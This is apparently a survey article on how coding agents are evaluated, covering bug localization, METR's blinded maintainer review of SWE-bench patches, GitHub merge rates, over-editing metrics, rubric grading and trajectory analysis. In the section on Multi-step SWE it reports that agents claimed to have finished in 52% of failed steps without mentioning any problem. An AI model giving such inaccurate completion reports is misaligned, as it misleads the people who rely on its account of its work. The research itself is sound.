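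An agent can score zero even when it understood the bug. The researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5.4's zero-scoring diagnoses, and in four of them the agent had explained the failure correctly but blamed a different place in the code.

Language models can find nearly all one-line faults in short programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, put 610 such faults into solutions to programming puzzles. Three models found between 98.2% and 99.9% of them just by reading the code and the problem description. The grading rule mattered more after the researchers rewrote the programs in unusual ways, which often split a statement over several lines. On the rewritten programs, GPT-6 Luna scored 96.7% when any line of the faulty statement counted and 89.4% when only the exact line did.

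A model can also fix a bug without locating it precisely, by rewriting the code around it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts known bugs into programs and measures

precision = (necessary line edits) / (all line edits),

with a small allowance for extra lines. Without the allowance, a model that edits 20 lines to fix a one-line bug scores 5%. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the unit tests about equally often (76.1% and 75.7%), but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. The prompt had told both to make minimal changes.

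### Whether agents benefit from a debugger

A debugger lets a developer pause a program at a chosen line, look at its variables and continue one step at a time. Agents can use one, but they usually run the program and print values instead. When Daxerer and colleagues made a debugger optional, the models used it in at most 6.2% of runs. Encouraging them to use the debugger and other ways of running the code raised accuracy on the rewritten programs by at most 2.1 points over reading alone, and took 15 to 27 times as many tokens. These programs were easy, which left little room for improvement.

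*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) tested debuggers on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It compared an agent that had a shell with one that had a Python debugger and a limited way to run scripts. Both could search and edit code and run tests. Each agent made three attempts per task, and an attempt succeeded if it passed the task's hidden tests.

| Model | Shell | Debugger | Two shell attempts | One attempt with each |
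|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |

The last two columns give the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. In any single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved some tasks that the shell agent missed. Much of this difference was luck rather than a sign that the two tools suit different bugs, because a second attempt with the shell helped more than an attempt with the debugger. Magnuson and colleagues prevented the debugger agent from editing code until it had used the debugger, because it had made careless edits without this rule. The shell agent had no such restriction.

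Agents may benefit more from debugging tools designed for them. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) reports gains of 6.2% to 18.5% from adding one to existing agents, though the models in its experiments are older. Guo and colleagues also built an agent that writes a separate test for each behaviour the issue requires, runs the tests under a debugger and uses the results to write a diagnosis before it edits anything. Averaged across five models, it resolved 59.4% of the Python bug-fixing tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more than two simpler agents. Removing either the extra tests or the diagnosis lowered its resolve rate significantly.

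## Asking maintainers whether they would merge the patch

In March 2026, METR asked maintainers whether they would accept agents' patches. Other researchers count how many of the pull requests agents open on GitHub are merged. This gives them far more data, but whether a pull request is merged depends on many things besides the code.

### METR's review

METR paid four active maintainers to review patches for their own projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

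The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already merged. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood at the time, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written it. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any request, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

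The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Since every one of these had once been good enough to merge, METR treats 68% as the best score that anyone could expect from this kind of review, and divides by it:

adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68.

A raw rate of 34% therefore becomes 50%. METR counts patches that failed the tests as rejected.

On average, the agents' adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test score (standard error 2.7), and the gap was 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. Maintainers turned down about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

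The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones. It is also based on only 47 patches, so the 95% Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points using 54% and about 29 points using 80%, so its size is uncertain, but a gap remains in both cases.

The maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a merge, so many of the disagreements over these patches were about finishing touches. When METR applied this lower standard to the agents' patches too, the agents' scores were again about half their test scores.

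### Why maintainers turned patches down

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs of its own.
- Breaks other code: the patch fixes the issue but damages something else in the project.
- Code quality: the patch works but is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's standards.
- Other: the maintainer didn't document a reason.

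If the maintainers were right, the tests wrongly accepted the patches in the first two groups. Better tests could catch these patches, but they couldn't catch most code quality problems.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 barely improved the merge rate. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

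METR also looked at whether the gap is growing, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it is. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), a difference significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

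### Weaknesses in the design

Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. METR removed stray debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for. It also told them the patches had passed an automated check, which replaced the continuous integration that METR couldn't run on such old versions of the code.

The human patches had a different advantage, because developers had usually revised them after review, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, or guessed from the style that an agent had written others. Recognising the human patches would have raised the 68% baseline and made the agents look worse.

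The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could mean that the project has higher standards or that METR recruited a strict maintainer. Reviewing several patches for the same issue doesn't seem to have made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, because the order of the patches had no detectable effect on their decisions.

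METR's treatment of patches that failed the tests is more doubtful. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and a maintainer accepted a failing patch for only one of those issues. Correcting for this hardly changed the results. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and the audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu found overly strict tests in a larger share of the benchmark. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failing patches, the true gap is smaller than METR's figure.

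The agents might also do better with a different setup, since METR used runs from before the harness upgrade that raised Epoch AI's scores. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It claims that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. It doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, that it compared agents and people on equal terms, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

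### Evidence on 2026 models

The closest work on newer models uses criteria that maintainers write in advance instead of asking for their verdict on each patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. Patches that fail any blocker score zero, and the rest earn partial credit.

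One task is to write a function for printing warnings throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of long warnings and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch still fails a blocker because if the function were later changed to print somewhere else, only the first line of those warnings would move.

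Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. This isn't a merge rate, but since no patch can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of the model's attempts must have cleared every blocker, and the true share is probably higher. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) used a similar scheme on 100 other tasks, and the same model scored 67.3%.

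Neither benchmark can show whether METR's gap has closed. Both consist of deliberately hard tasks, and a written criterion can miss a fault that a reviewer would notice. Lu, Pan and colleagues tested their criteria with deliberately bad solutions and with valid alternatives, but they don't report having maintainers check the verdicts in a blind review. Cognition also sells an agent and enters its own model. Answering the question directly would require maintainers to review patches from 2026 agents that had passed the same tests.

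Individual maintainers do report progress. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) gives one maintainer's impression of one project, the terminal library SwiftTerm. De Icaza estimates that 80% of its pull requests now involve AI and says the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Most studies of agents' pull requests in real projects use AIDev, a public dataset. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) started from a version with 932,791 pull requests by five agents, including 33,596 with full records of comments and reviews.

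*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 closed pull requests that people had commented on, all from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Projects had merged 63% of them. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only performance fixes, meant to make software faster or less wasteful, in projects with more than 100 stars. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 closed fixes.

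| Agent | Merged, requests of all kinds | Merged, performance fixes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 71% of 3,989 | 73% of 408 |
| Cursor | 71% of 788 | 42% of 89 |
| Claude Code | 61% of 213 | 73% of 51 |
| GitHub Copilot | 59% of 1,429 | 50% of 397 |
| Devin | 54% of 3,380 | 30% of 145 |

Cursor is ahead of Claude Code in one column and far behind in the other. The kind of task may partly explain this, but the two samples also differ in their projects and in how the researchers filtered them.

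Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones from the first half of 2025, in the five projects that had the most of both. The projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's. Much of the difference comes from who is allowed to merge, so it doesn't reflect code quality alone.

### Who holds the merge button

Some agents, including Devin and Copilot, open pull requests from their own accounts, so someone else has to merge the work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the account of the person running them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) notes that this person is often a regular developer on the project, who can merge the request without asking anyone. Yoshioka and colleagues found that, among merged requests, submitters had merged their own in 77.5% of agent cases and 57.6% of human ones.

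A merge of this kind may involve no review. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, opened a pull request with a 19-line Codex fix and merged it four minutes later. The fix was supposed to store some data so the program wouldn't have to recalculate it. As Qi and colleagues point out, the new code never stores the data, so the program still recalculates it every time.

Devin made nearly all the agent requests in the five projects that Qi and colleagues compared, and it couldn't merge its own work. The table separates decisions to approve from decisions to merge. A third party is anyone other than the request's author.

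| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a third party | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among approved requests | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among unapproved requests | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Requests that a third party had approved were merged at the same rate whether an agent or a person had written them. The merge rates differed most for unapproved requests, where people mostly merged their own. If projects had merged the agents' unapproved requests at the human rate of 61%, the agents' overall merge rate would have been 0.35 × 95% + 0.65 × 61% ≈ 73%. Raising only the agents' approval rate, from 35% to 53%, would have brought their overall merge rate to 56%.

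The approval gap doesn't measure quality alone either, because reviewers could see who wrote each request. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some output. No one approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved it within seven minutes.

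Approval habits also differ between projects. At Airbyte, a data-integration project, third parties approved 72 of 169 agent requests but 17 of 162 human ones, because developers usually merged their own work without approval.

### What a closed or merged request means

Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799 requests, but a rejected request doesn't always contain bad code. Peralta and colleagues read a sample of 353 rejected requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or a long silence, and 33.1% showed no reason. If the sample is typical, the agents' own failures account for between 13% and 25% of all closed requests, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were the agents' fault.

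Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, which inflates its count of rejections. Maintainers also reject requests without reading the code. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), most of the requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work were closed without comment or review, and for some the only reason given was that the code looked AI-generated. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that some projects, such as the drawing tool tldraw, now refuse all outside pull requests.

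A merge is weak evidence that the code works. Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged performance fixes and found that nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour in ways the description didn't mention. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run, so these aren't typical rates. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed merged requests and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests as for people's in the same projects.

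A fair comparison also needs similar requests from agents and humans, which can be hard to find. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, looked for a human request of about the same date and size in the same project for each of 3,760 agent requests, and found no candidate for 2,194. Some of the "human" requests may also be agents' work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list the traces that agents leave in a repository and warn that they are incomplete.

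Merge rates are therefore useful to a project that wants to know what happens to the pull requests it receives from agents. They are a poor way to rank agents or compare them with people, and a blinded review of a few dozen patches can be better evidence for those comparisons.

### A protocol for a small blinded review

The author is hidden because reviewers apply different standards when they know who wrote the patch. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that, when unsure about a request, they were more likely to withhold approval if an AI had written it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked respondents about changes that had already passed continuous integration. For changes that only restructure code, 146 were less willing to accept an AI's version than a human's without an explanation, and 21 were more willing. Both surveys record what people say they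 would do, which may differ from how they review.

1. Choose about 100 recently resolved issues on which the agent's patch passes the tests. Leave out any issue whose original fix one of the reviewers wrote or reviewed.

2. At random, pick half of the issues to represent the agent and half to represent the developers. Reviewers then see each issue once, and can't compare two patches for it.

3. Decide which version of the developer's patch to use. The first version submitted is the fairer comparison for an agent that gets one attempt. The merged version shows how often reviewers accept finished work, as in METR's baseline.

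4. Add 10 to 20 agent patches that failed the tests, chosen at random, and analyse them separately. They show how often the tests reject work that a maintainer would take.

5. Remove names, dates, links and automatic signatures, and rewrite every description to the same template. If you delete debugging files, delete them from both groups and say so.

6. Run the project's continuous integration on every patch and show reviewers the output. If the project expects tests with a fix, tell the agent before it starts, and let reviewers hold every patch to that rule.

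7. Recruit at least two maintainers per project and have both review the same 30 patches independently. Check their agreement early. Dautovi and Wu had two people label the evidence in 25 pull requests, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.15. If agreement is that low, discuss the disagreements and clarify the instructions before going on.

8. For each patch, ask whether the reviewer would merge it as it stands, the main reason if not, and how long the review took. After all the decisions are in, ask who the reviewer thinks wrote each patch. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding failed, and the report should say so.

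9. Report both raw merge rates as well as the adjusted one, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the human baseline. If reviewers accept a share *a* of *n* agent patches and a share *h* of *m* human ones, an approximate 95% interval for the adjusted rate is

(*a*/*h*) × exp(±1.96 √((1 − *a*)/(*na*) + (1 − *h*)/(*mh*))).

Suppose maintainers accept 21 of 50 agent patches (42%) and 35 of 50 human ones (70%). Dividing the agent rate by the human rate gives an adjusted rate of 60%, with an interval from 41% to 87%. A review of this size can detect a gap as large as the one METR found, but can't measure the gap precisely. With 100 patches in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 46% to 78%.

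## Judging the quality of a patch beyond its tests

People often criticize coding agents for over-editing, or changing more code than the task needs. Maintainers in METR's review rejected some working patches for being wordy, and size comparisons seem to support the criticism. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' fixes. Every system's patches were larger on average, and the median system changed 122% more lines.

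Larger patches take longer to review, but a line count doesn't show whether the extra lines were needed. Comparing the line counts of agents' patches and reference patches is also unequal, because reference patches leave out the developers' tests, while agents' patches include any tests the agents wrote. The four systems with the most bloated patches were also the four that most often left tests or bug-reproducing scripts in them.

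### Reverting a patch block by block

In November 2026, three Microsoft researchers tested whether the extra edits were needed. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, 6,728 of them on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file is one block.
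2. Restore one block to its original text and leave the rest of the patch in place.
3. Rerun the task's tests. If the patch now fails, the block was needed.
4. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

The main measure is

code necessity = (needed code blocks) / (all code blocks).

In an example adapted from Goel and colleagues, the function `parse_date()` crashes on an empty string, although it should return `None`. An agent submits a patch with five blocks:

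| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Return `None` for an empty string | Fail | Needed |
| Raise an error if the input isn't text | Pass | Unneeded |
| Write a message to the log | Pass | Unneeded |
| Rename a variable | Pass | Unneeded |
| Add a test for the empty string | – | Not graded |

Code necessity is 1/4. The formula leaves out the test block because SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so reverting that block could never change the result.

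On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Excluding test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Goel and colleagues count all test edits and all unneeded blocks as extra edits. Tests made up 61% of these extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments or formatting 5%. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are larger new features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

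A maintainer may well want the added tests. On 271 tasks, they caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers inserted into the patched code, while the benchmark's tests caught 77% and the project's existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

Average code necessity on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no significant difference, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were about equal, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

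These averages make patches look tidier than they are, because a patch with a single code block automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified have only one block. Across all patches combined, 33% of the developers' code blocks and about 26% of the agents' were not needed to pass the tests.

### Why a stronger check reverses the ranking

A block of code may do something useful even if the tests pass without it. To find such blocks, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on that patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. If removing the block made the program behave less like the developer's version, they reclassified the block as needed.

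They also tried a looser rule, under which a block is needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour at all.

| A block is needed if removing it | Agents | Developers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the task's tests | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| Fails the tests or moves behaviour away from the developer's | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| Fails the tests or changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

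The middle row favours developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. Any developer's block that changes the program's behaviour counts as needed, since it matches the developer's version by definition. As a result, 84% of the developers' doubtful blocks were counted as needed. An agent's block has to make the same change the developer made, and only 35% of the doubtful ones did. In the `parse_date()` example, the check for non-text input changes what the program does, but the developer's fix has no such check, so the block still counts as unneeded.

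The looser rule has the opposite fault. It counts that check as needed whether or not anyone wanted it. None of the three rules can settle whether agents or developers write less unneeded code. That would require people to judge the blocks without knowing who wrote them. Goel and colleagues prepared such a review but haven't carried it out. Their results do show that about 89% of the agents' doubtful code changes what the program does, so a reviewer has to read it.

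Code necessity also distinguishes models with similar resolve rates. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6% of tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4% and left 1.23.

Removing the unneeded code afterwards is hard. Agents wrote 83% of it while building the fix, and only 4% was left over from debugging. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block and drop the rest, the models removed 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed. An automatic method removed any block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer passed the task's tests.

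### Small bugs with a known fix

In a September 2026 study, *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions. They didn't have to judge which changes were needed, because the smallest natural repair was to undo the bugs. Half of the repairs required changing a single code token, such as a name, number or operator.

Their measure of edit fidelity, or how closely a repair keeps to the original code, is

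excess edit distance = *d*(model's repair, buggy code) − *d*(known repair, buggy code),

where *d* is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one. A model that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

The average excess across 50 model settings was 0.195, counting only repairs that passed the tests. In one case, the known repair changed a single line, while GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to validate and clean up the input. Among these passing repairs, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had more than four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7.

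Three developers then compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote each one. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which better preserved the original. Among pairs with a clear majority, the repair with the smaller excess was judged easier to review 95% of the time. The developers were volunteers who knew the researchers. They judged short functions, so the result may not hold for patches that touch several files.

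A repair with high excess doesn't always contain unnecessary edits. In a separate check of 100 such repairs, one person judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and couldn't decide about the other four.

Zhu and colleagues lowered the average excess to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt. Luo, Keung and colleagues had found little benefit from such instructions, since systems with an explicit one wrote patches about as large as those without. But those systems differed in many other ways, while Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their experiment is better evidence of what an instruction does, at least for small repairs.

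### How the two studies fit together

Zhu and colleagues found widespread over-editing, while Goel and colleagues found that agents' code was about as necessary as developers'. These findings can both be right because Zhu and colleagues compare models' code with the smallest known repair rather than with developers' code. Developers don't always write the smallest repair, so a model can exceed the minimum and still write no more code than a developer would.

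The tasks differ too. In a ten-line function with one wrong operator, almost any other change is excess. The model also had no repository to consult, and the prompt asked it to "fix and complete" the function, which may have invited additions. Issues in SWE-bench Verified usually need more code, and an agent can look at how the rest of the project handles similar cases.

Code necessity and excess edit distance also detect different kinds of over-editing. If a model rewrites all ten lines as a single block to correct one operator, reverting that block brings the bug back, so code necessity is 1 even though the excess edit distance is large. Code necessity can detect unneeded additions elsewhere in the patch, but not unneeded changes inside a block that also contains the fix. An evaluator should report code necessity alongside the number of changed lines, count tests and code separately, and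 measure developers' patches in the same way.

### Grading with a rubric instead of tests

A rubric is a checklist of what a good patch should do. In FrontierCode, maintainers write the criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent write the criteria and used them to pick the best of 16 patches for the same issue. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method to compare coding agents without running code.

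An agent first explores the repository as it was before the fix. It sees the issue and the number of lines in the reference patch, but not the patch itself. It then writes about ten yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The criteria cover where the patch makes changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it causes collateral damage, and how the code should behave when it runs. A second model, which can't open the repository, reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of criterion *i*, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, then

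rubric score = Σ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A rubric for the `parse_date()` issue might require that the function return `None` for an empty string (weight 3) and still read valid dates (3), and that the patch leave unrelated code alone (2) and include a test (1). The five-block patch fails only the third criterion, so it scores 7/9, or 0.78. Writing a rubric cost about $0.25 per task, and grading a patch cost about half a cent.

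Gerek and colleagues used a rubric to score 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time (an AUROC of 0.826, where 0.5 is chance). Ranking the systems using only their failed patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by resolve rate (a Spearman correlation of 0.968, where 1 means the same order). Failed patches from better agents apparently came closer to meeting the requirements.

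The method is less convincing for judging a strong agent's individual patches. The weakest system's passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than its failing ones, but for the strongest system the difference was only 0.06. The rubrics may miss the subtler faults of strong agents, or some of their correct patches may have failed the tests.

Individual cases show both problems:

- In django-16667, the task whose test demands the unstated value `"0-0-0"`, nine patches that handled the crash sensibly got a perfect rubric score but failed the test.
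- In django-14122, a patch passed the tests but broke how Django groups results when a query sets its own ordering. The rubric had a criterion for this and the patch scored only 0.083, although some of the other criteria it failed were unfair.
- In astropy-8707, a patch contained a badly indented line that stopped the code from loading. It still scored 0.943.
- In django-10914, four patches made the same effective change and no others. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

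A basic syntax check would have caught the astropy error without a full test environment. Unfair criteria are harder to remove. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-5 to review rubric-based objections to patches that had passed the tests. GPT-5 rated 54% of the objections useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% too specific, redundant or otherwise unhelpful.

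Scores also depend on which rubric the agent writes. Grading a patch again with the same rubric gave nearly the same score, but using a newly written rubric changed the score by about 0.11 on average. Evaluators should therefore use the same rubrics for every agent they compare, preferably several per task. They also shouldn't take a score of 0.8 to mean that a patch is 80% finished, because the developers' own patches averaged 0.814.

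Gerek and colleagues checked their rubric scores mainly against test results. This supports using rubrics where tests are missing, but it is weak evidence that rubrics measure the qualities tests leave out. Checking that would require maintainers to rank patches that all pass the tests.

### Building on the agent's own code

Maintainable code is easy to change, so one way to test for it is to have the agent change its own work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs Lua 5.1 code, then upgrades it release by release to Lua 5.5. Hidden checks grade the work on each request and, in most tasks, also retest earlier features. The agent solves the task only if it passes the checks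 for every request.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks, averaged over four attempts per task. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

The gap between step and task success rates doesn't by itself show that agents write code they can't maintain. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, an agent would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because successes cluster in the same runs. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. Poor earlier code could cause this clustering, but so could differences between easy and hard tasks or strong and weak models. An old mistake can also cause several later steps to fail when the checks retest it.

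Agents often didn't detect their own failures. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. Lack of time rarely explained the failures, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Many agents had checked their code only against the public tests or against their own tests, which repeated their misreadings of the specification.

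*Multi-step SWE* grades almost entirely what the program does. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, also measure how the code changes as an agent extends it, using 36 problems with 196 stages. They call one of their measures structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. For each function,

complexity mass = (independent paths through the function) × √(lines of code),

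and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which has a mass of 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines, which have a mass of 20 each. Erosion is then 200/400, or 50%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Prompts that asked for better code improved the initial code but didn't slow its decline.

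The comparison with human projects is rough because the researchers based the list of wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written, so it may miss habits more common among people. The standard prompt also asked agents only to solve the problem, whereas established projects usually have reviewers. The rise within agents' own runs is stronger evidence, since there the study compares each program with its earlier versions, but it doesn't show that the decline in quality caused later failures.

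A direct test would have an agent attempt the same step twice, once starting from its own earlier code and once from a sound reference solution. If it did better from the reference, the difference would show how much its earlier code had hurt its performance. Zeng and colleagues already have a reference solution for every step and plan to make this comparison.

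## Comparing how agents and developers work

A patch doesn't show how its author arrived at it. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) describes a task from ytmusicapi, a Python library for YouTube Music, that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts. Opus took 67 actions on average, and Sol took 12. To judge whether either model works like a developer, an evaluator has to measure its working style and compare it with records of developers at work.

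### Turning a trajectory into data

Raw trajectories are hard to compare because each harness has its own tools and log format. One agent may read a file with a built-in viewer and another with a shell command. Researchers therefore sort every command into a small set of actions, such as search, read, edit and test, then count the actions or study their order.

Suppose an agent is fixing the customer-export crash from the earlier example. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser, a program that sorts commands by fixed rules, would classify its work roughly like this:

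| What the agent does | Category |
|---|---|
| Searches the repository for "export" | Search |
| Opens the export code | Read |
| Changes the export code | Edit |
| Runs the export tests, which fail | Test |
| Rereads part of the export code | Read |
| Changes it again | Edit |
| Runs the export tests, which pass | Test |
| Looks over all its changes with `git diff` | Inspection |

Badertdinov and Golubev calculate six measures from such a list:

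- Total actions: 8, since submitting doesn't count.
- Exploration, the share of actions that are searches or reads: 3 of 8, or 37.5%.
- Edits to files other than tests: 2.
- Test runs: 2.
- Repeated failures, where the agent runs the same failing command again straight away: 0.
- Unproductive tail, the actions after the last edit or passing test: 1.

The name of the last measure is harsh, because the "unproductive" action here is a final review of the changes, which a careful developer would also do.

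Other researchers keep more detail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* codes each action together with its result, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different symbols. *What Resolve Rate Hides* lines up two runs by finding the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both. The leftover actions show where the runs diverged.

### Different methods behind equal scores

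Badertdinov and Golubev of Nebius analysed 143,209 trajectories on SWE-rebench tasks, from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. They found 60 pairs of systems with the same harness, different models, and resolve rates within one percentage point of each other. The two systems differed significantly on at least two of the six measures in all 60 pairs, and on at least three in 58 of them.

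Badertdinov and Golubev split each system's repeated runs into two random halves and compared them to see how often chance differences between runs would produce such results. The halves differed on at least two measures in only 6.4% of comparisons, and on at least three in 0.8%.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the differences, but a statistically significant difference can still be small. Systems with equal resolve rates may also have solved different tasks. Three case studies, including the ytmusicapi task, avoid this problem because Opus 5 and Sol solved each task every time. Opus took at least three times as many actions as Sol on each, but Badertdinov and Golubev picked these tasks to illustrate contrasts.

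Action counts also depend on how much an agent does in one command. On the ytmusicapi task, Sol asked for up to 800 lines of a file at once, while Opus made many narrow searches. Opus took almost six times as many actions, but it didn't necessarily read six times as much code.

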